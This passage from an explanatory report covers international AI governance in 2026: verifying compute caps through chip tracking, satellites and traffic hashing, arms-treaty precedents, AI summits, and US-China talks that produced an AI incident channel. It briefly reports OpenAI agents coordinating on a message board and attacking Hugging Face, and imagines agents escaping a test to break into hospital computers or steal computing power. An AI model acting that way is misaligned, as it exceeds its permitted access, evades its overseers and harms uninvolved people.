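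They think inspectors could now track each new chip from fabrication to its installation in a monitored building, because so few companies make them. A factory that refused to admit inspectors would have to stop production. For this to cover Huawei's chips, Beijing would have to let foreign inspectors into China's own chip plants.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The rest are about 1.1 million attributed to China and 3.4 million with other owners, some of whom are unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch has identified the sites that house about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

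Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment, as they did at Horinger. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. The table compares that limit with the time a site would need to reach the lowest and highest training caps among the proposals they studied, if its chips ran at half speed.

| H100s at the site | What outsiders can see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
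|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Usually visible from space | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive | 8 months | 630 years |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal to enforce a cap of 10²⁷, because a site too small for them to find would take years to reach it. They could do little to enforce the 10²⁴ cap in MIRI's draft, which would depend on an accurate count of chips. MIRI chose a low cap as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, but this makes its agreement harder to check.

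The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public analysis. Its software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but cannot rule out that a determined government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records provide another check. A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and inspectors would need help from local power companies.

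### Checking the declared chips

Scher and colleagues designed the verification measures in MIRI's draft agreement to work between countries that don't trust each other. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips using sales records, power data, compulsory reports from owners and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site at short notice, known as a challenge inspection. The United States and China would each keep the right to investigate independently, so neither would have to rely on an international agency.

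The draft requires finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. Otherwise China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. Software that reports what a chip is doing doesn't solve this, because an owner could leave it off a chip that nobody else knew about.

Once the chips were in monitored buildings, inspectors would have continuous access to them at first. They would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. For the medium-sized training runs the draft allows, they would also check that developers used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest banned research.

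Koopmanschap and Barten describe several ways to check declared chips. Cameras can show whether anyone has moved or altered them, and external instruments can measure their power use and network traffic. Inspectors can rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If they still have doubts, they can switch the chips off and make sure they stay off.

Switching chips off is crude, but it needs no new technology, and it makes a complete stop easier to verify than a slowdown. Inspectors can see that a building has no power, but to confirm that a developer is advancing at an agreed rate, they have to understand what it is doing. Most governments and companies would want to keep using the AI they have, so they would need an arrangement between a complete stop and a slowdown.

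Researchers are working on this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, proposes a way to check declared work after the fact. It uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes if anyone alters the data. The process has three steps:

1. The inspecting side records a hash and a time for all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre.
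2. The owner declares what work the chips did.
3. When the inspectors ask, the owner has to show that the declared work would have produced the traffic they recorded.

A developer that also trained a model in secret would have traffic it couldn't explain. The hashes don't reveal the contents of the traffic, so the owner can keep most of its secrets until somebody asks for a check. The method is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust, which is useful because neither China nor the United States is likely to trust the other's chips to report on its data centres.

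Someone still has to decide whether the declared work complies with the agreement and search for undeclared data centres, which the method can't find.

Other technical tools aren't ready either. In 2025, Scher and colleagues described remote checks on chips as at an early stage, and Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that researchers hadn't finished the methods for monitoring declared chips. An agreement signed next year would probably have to begin with inspectors, cameras and power switches. A government that really feared superintelligence might accept these intrusive measures for a few years while engineers developed something better.

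### Better algorithms and military secrets

Better algorithms gradually weaken any system based on counting chips. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

A violation that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in a little over four. A site with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide, but one with 1,000 looks like any other commercial building. The agreement's limits would have to fall as fast as the number of chips needed, and inspectors would have more and more chips to account for. Eventually they might have to worry about consumer hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

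Progress on algorithms would probably slow during a pause. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He is much less hopeful about a pause of several decades. Governments would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself to be sure that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms. But he thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research, so an agreement could be worth having even if it couldn't last.

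Military work is the other hard case. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects regional powers, and that great powers haven't accepted anything as intrusive. They also explain why cyberweapons are harder to inspect than ordinary ones. A cyberweapon usually exploits a flaw that its target doesn't know about, so it may become useless once the target finds out, whereas a missile is just as destructive after an inspector has counted it. An army that uses AI to develop cyberweapons would therefore resist letting anyone see what its chips were doing.

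If an agreement exempted military data centres, a government that wanted to cheat would put its secret project in one. The agreement could instead limit the total number of chips the army may have, without requiring the army to disclose how it uses them. That would leave some risk, but much less than an unlimited exemption would.

Finding a violation also doesn't stop it. A country could openly expel the inspectors and use its chips to train a banned model, perhaps before sanctions had any effect. Carlsmith thinks the threat of cyberattacks or air strikes might be needed as a last resort. He suggests members could build approved data centres where others could easily attack them if the agreement collapsed. The threat of attack might discourage a small country from leaving, but carrying it out against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous.

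### One treaty that held and one that didn't

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) treats the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the ban on chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for AI because both combine binding promises with technical inspections. The arms agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer match for two rivals that already lead in a technology.

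The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The two sides exchanged lists of their weapons, and inspectors visited bases to check the lists. American inspectors also watched the gates of a Russian missile factory. Each side monitored the rest by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They disputed details, but both met the limits by the 2001 deadline, and the treaty stayed in force until it expired in 2009.

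The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, Moscow secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's former leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

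Alibek's account fits a stag hunt without verification. The United States had given up its biological weapons, but it had no good way to prove this to people who assumed it had kept them.

The two treaties differed in more than their inspections. Missiles are large and need special factories, while a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes biological weapons. START also left both countries with thousands of warheads, so a few dozen hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance, whereas a small secret stock can matter a great deal under a complete ban.

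A third treaty broke down after its inspections ended. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspections confirmed that they did. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had noticed the missile without inspectors, but Russia kept it despite years of complaints.

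None of these treaties is a precedent for giving up superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which great powers chose not to build an important weapon that had no substitute. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Superintelligence might have no substitute, but a state that expected to lose control of it would not be giving up a usable weapon.

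Large clusters of chips are more like missiles than germ research, so a limit on large training runs that left both countries with plenty of computing power would share most of the features that helped START hold. Research on algorithms is more like germ research, so an agreement that also had to stop a few dozen people in an ordinary office from looking for better algorithms would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention.

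## How far governments have cooperated

Governments have held summits, signed statements and tested a few models together, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. The two countries haven't begun to negotiate limits on AI development, which could take years. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate the START nuclear arms treaty, with a long break in the middle. Governments have accepted little so far, but that doesn't prove a stronger agreement is out of reach.

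### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and three more have followed.

| Summit | Who signed | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To study the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, one of them Chinese; 27 countries and the EU, without China | Companies would publish safety frameworks and hold back models they couldn't make safe enough; governments would work on common risk thresholds |
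| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI |

More countries signed the AI summit declarations as the promises in them became vaguer. The United States did not sign in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. It signed again in New Delhi, where the declaration committed it to almost nothing.

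The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises, so it is the best test of whether promises led to anything. Ministers hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but that summit adopted none. Most of the companies did better and published frameworks, but each chose its own thresholds. The most durable result of the Bletchley summit is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, which participants commissioned there.

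Several governments also set up institutes to test frontier models. Ten of these (from the US, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and others) formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. They have run joint exercises to check, for instance, whether testers in different countries get the same results from the same model in different languages. This is useful groundwork for a common standard, since countries can't apply one if their testers disagree about what a model did. But China isn't a member, and the institutes can't block a model's release. Britain and the US have dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes.

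The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over frontier developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly "global dialogue" on AI governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The panel summarises the evidence but does not recommend policies or cover military AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

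China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed earlier. It started in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). None of these bodies combines the willing membership of both leading countries with authority over what developers may train.

### Answers to the call for a slowdown

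Amodei published his appeal for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi Jinping was due at the White House. Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both governments had rejected the idea by 14 September. Trump phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage, and told the audience over speakerphone that nothing Amodei had said would "stop our progress". China's foreign ministry said that such fearmongering would only hinder sound global governance of AI.

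Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). A proposal fails if each side believes the other would gain from it, even though they can't both be right. The Chinese charge had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep the chip controls during the slowdown. Trump's charge is harder to explain, because the leading country would keep its lead if both slowed down equally. He presumably expected that China would cheat or that only American companies would comply.

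According to Hsiao, European governments answered that halting AI wasn't an option. Amodei hadn't asked for a halt, and he also considers a pause infeasible. But Europe had little reason to welcome a common pace of development, because its developers are behind.

The companies then took their case to the United Nations. On 23 September Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with small agreements everybody could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Countries would next build ways to verify one another's promises, and then a global alert system. Roytburg reports that Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI would slow its own development again.

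Other speakers were more worried about who would control the rules. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, safeguards on closed American models stopped his staff from using those models for defence, so they used an open Chinese model instead. This is a good argument for exempting defenders from some restrictions, but it is less relevant to whether anyone should slow AI development, because slower development might also have meant weaker attackers.

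The day before the summit, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xi's statement didn't commit China to anything, since no government wants to lose control of AI, though it sounded more cooperative than Trump's.

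### One deal in two texts

The two governments had been discussing AI since at least May, when Trump visited Beijing. Stan (2026) writes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the meeting produced no written agreement on guardrails. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the China scholar Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) found that the two official accounts of the visit used the phrase "strategic stability" for different things, and she called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) described the meeting as having put AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

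Just before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but they didn't hold a second round. China's commerce ministry still called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI between the two countries.

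The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the outcome late on 25 September, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gave the Chinese version the next day. AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list and takes up three sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording.

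| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
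| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters because the American term is so broad.

The two governments gave very different accounts of the May summit, but their September texts match almost sentence for sentence, so officials had probably negotiated the wording. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The eight-point list contains no such promise. Wang may have meant attacks by criminals or terrorists on banks and power grids. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, had told Forlini that neither country wants to see such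 attacks.

Leaving "incident" undefined weakens the channel considerably. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which events would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, that would presumably be an incident. It's less obvious whether Washington should call if the agents have escaped but haven't yet reached China, if they are stealing computing power without damaging anything, or if they belong to the army. A government that doesn't want to call can decide that any of these falls outside the agreement.

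The channel also depends on what companies tell their own governments. OpenAI learned about its agents' message board only after the attack on Hugging Face, so in July the White House could not have warned anyone in time, whatever it had promised.

The US administration was quick to limit the scope of its talks with China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States, which this year chairs the G20 group of large economies, had also asked the group not to govern AI.

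### Shenzhen

Bessent described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November, a week before Trump left for the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testers in each country would then at least learn what the other considers dangerous. Comparing methods would be slow, however. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst whom Forlini interviewed, said in September that the two sides hadn't yet agreed on which models to test or what role governments should play. Some tests are also sensitive themselves, because a good test of whether a model can help build a pathogen has to contain some of the answers.

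Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Three claims about AI came out of the meeting, some better supported than others.

The first is about weapons. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne). He wasn't consistent about whether this covered "any" military decision or only major operations, which determines whether a single drone may choose its own target. A promise about all major operations would go well beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

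Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the agreement can't require developers to change what they do.

The third is the Chinese account, which contains neither of these agreements. In Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi proposes that the two countries communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI, and that they keep it under human control. The text records no reply from Trump beyond a general wish for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

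Beijing's silence doesn't show that Bessent was wrong, since governments often leave things out of these accounts and what he described is close to what Xi has said himself. But while both sides published the same three sentences in September, the most important commitment of the year, in November, rested on an American official's television interview. Neither the Chinese army nor, in practice, the American one can be expected to follow a rule that its own government hasn't announced.

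Even with a written version, compliance would be hard to check. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is "involved" in each decision, but an inspector who examined the weapon afterwards couldn't tell whether the officer had thought about any of those decisions.

Trump also opposed global rules at the wider summit. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders the risks of AI needed careful management but Washington would resist measures that stifled it. He said he wouldn't allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology.

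Three days before the leaders met, the US government announced its new limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including rented ones. Roytburg had listed looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September, so the timing was close to an insult. Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The survival of talks on AI through a serious quarrel about AI can be read as good news, but they may have survived because they have so far required little of anyone and because both leaders had tariffs and farm exports to settle.

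### From talk to binding limits

These commitments fall into four groups, each of which asks more of a government than the one before.

| Kind of commitment | Examples | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Summit declarations, the UN's global dialogue, the US-China dialogue | Well established |
| Information exchange | The *International AI Safety Report*, joint tests by national institutes, the US-China incident channel | China takes part in the report but not in the joint tests; the channel has no public definition of an incident |
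| Shared standards | The Seoul company frameworks, the EU's AI Act, "minimum guardrails", humans in major military decisions | Voluntary, regional or unwritten |
| Binding limits on frontier development | None | No negotiations |

The EU's AI Act is the strongest example of cooperation, because 27 countries apply the same duties to frontier models and can enforce them with fines. It shows that sovereign states can share rules for AI, but these states already belonged to a union with a common court, and almost none of them had a frontier developer to restrain. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but the treaty protects rights and democracy and doesn't limit which models anyone may train.

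The most that the United States and China have agreed to in writing is to exchange information, and there is no known case of their doing so. The military agreement would belong near the bottom of the table if both governments put it in writing, but it would restrict only how armies use AI and would not limit how fast companies build it.

### A hotline or a substitute

Many people compare the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments set up a direct line, which used teleprinters rather than telephones. They signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later and agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

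On this reading, governments start with easy agreements to build the trust that harder ones require. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) takes roughly this view of the September summit. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. An incident channel is worth having for that reason alone. If rogue AI agents from an American laboratory attacked Chinese power stations, an early and believable explanation might prevent retaliation, even if neither country ever accepted any limits on AI.

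The nuclear precedent is weaker evidence than it seems that small agreements lead to larger ones, because the hotline between Washington and Moscow didn't lead to the test ban. Diplomats had been negotiating the ban since 1958 and had worked out most of it by the summer of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis pushed governments to agree to both. For AI, governments have the equivalent of the hotline, or the beginnings of one, but they haven't had the equivalent of those five years of negotiation.

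A better model for the channel is the agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. It required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. Because the agreement defined which incidents required notification, officials could plan their response in advance. The September texts would need a similar definition.

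Another reason for caution is that China has tended to withdraw communication to show displeasure, whereas American officials want it most when relations are worst. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. If China closed an AI channel during a crisis over Taiwan, the two governments would be unable to use it when misreading a cyberattack was most dangerous. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication, which the two armed forces promised in September to conclude as soon as possible, might help.

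The less hopeful reading is that talks like these replace real limits, letting leaders tell a worried public that they are dealing with AI while leaving it, in Trump's words, exactly where it is. Some of the evidence supports this reading. The deal came less than two weeks after the loudest demand yet for a slowdown, and the administration has opposed stronger rules at the UN, at the G20 and in Shenzhen.

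The incident channel didn't replace limits, because no limits were on offer in September. Both governments had refused to slow down before they agreed to talk. The channel may still take some pressure off them later, particularly if another accident happens and they can point to the channel in response. So far it looks like a small first step, and nobody has committed to a second. It does give officials in both countries the job of discussing what could go wrong, which a refusal to talk would not have done.

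Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The tariff truce runs out on 10 January, so trade will probably take up most of their time, and Washington's request that the G20 stay out of AI makes a joint G20 text on it unlikely. The two leaders could still make useful progress without accepting any limits, by publishing a definition of an incident, naming the officials who will answer the call, and agreeing on public wording for the promise about military decisions.
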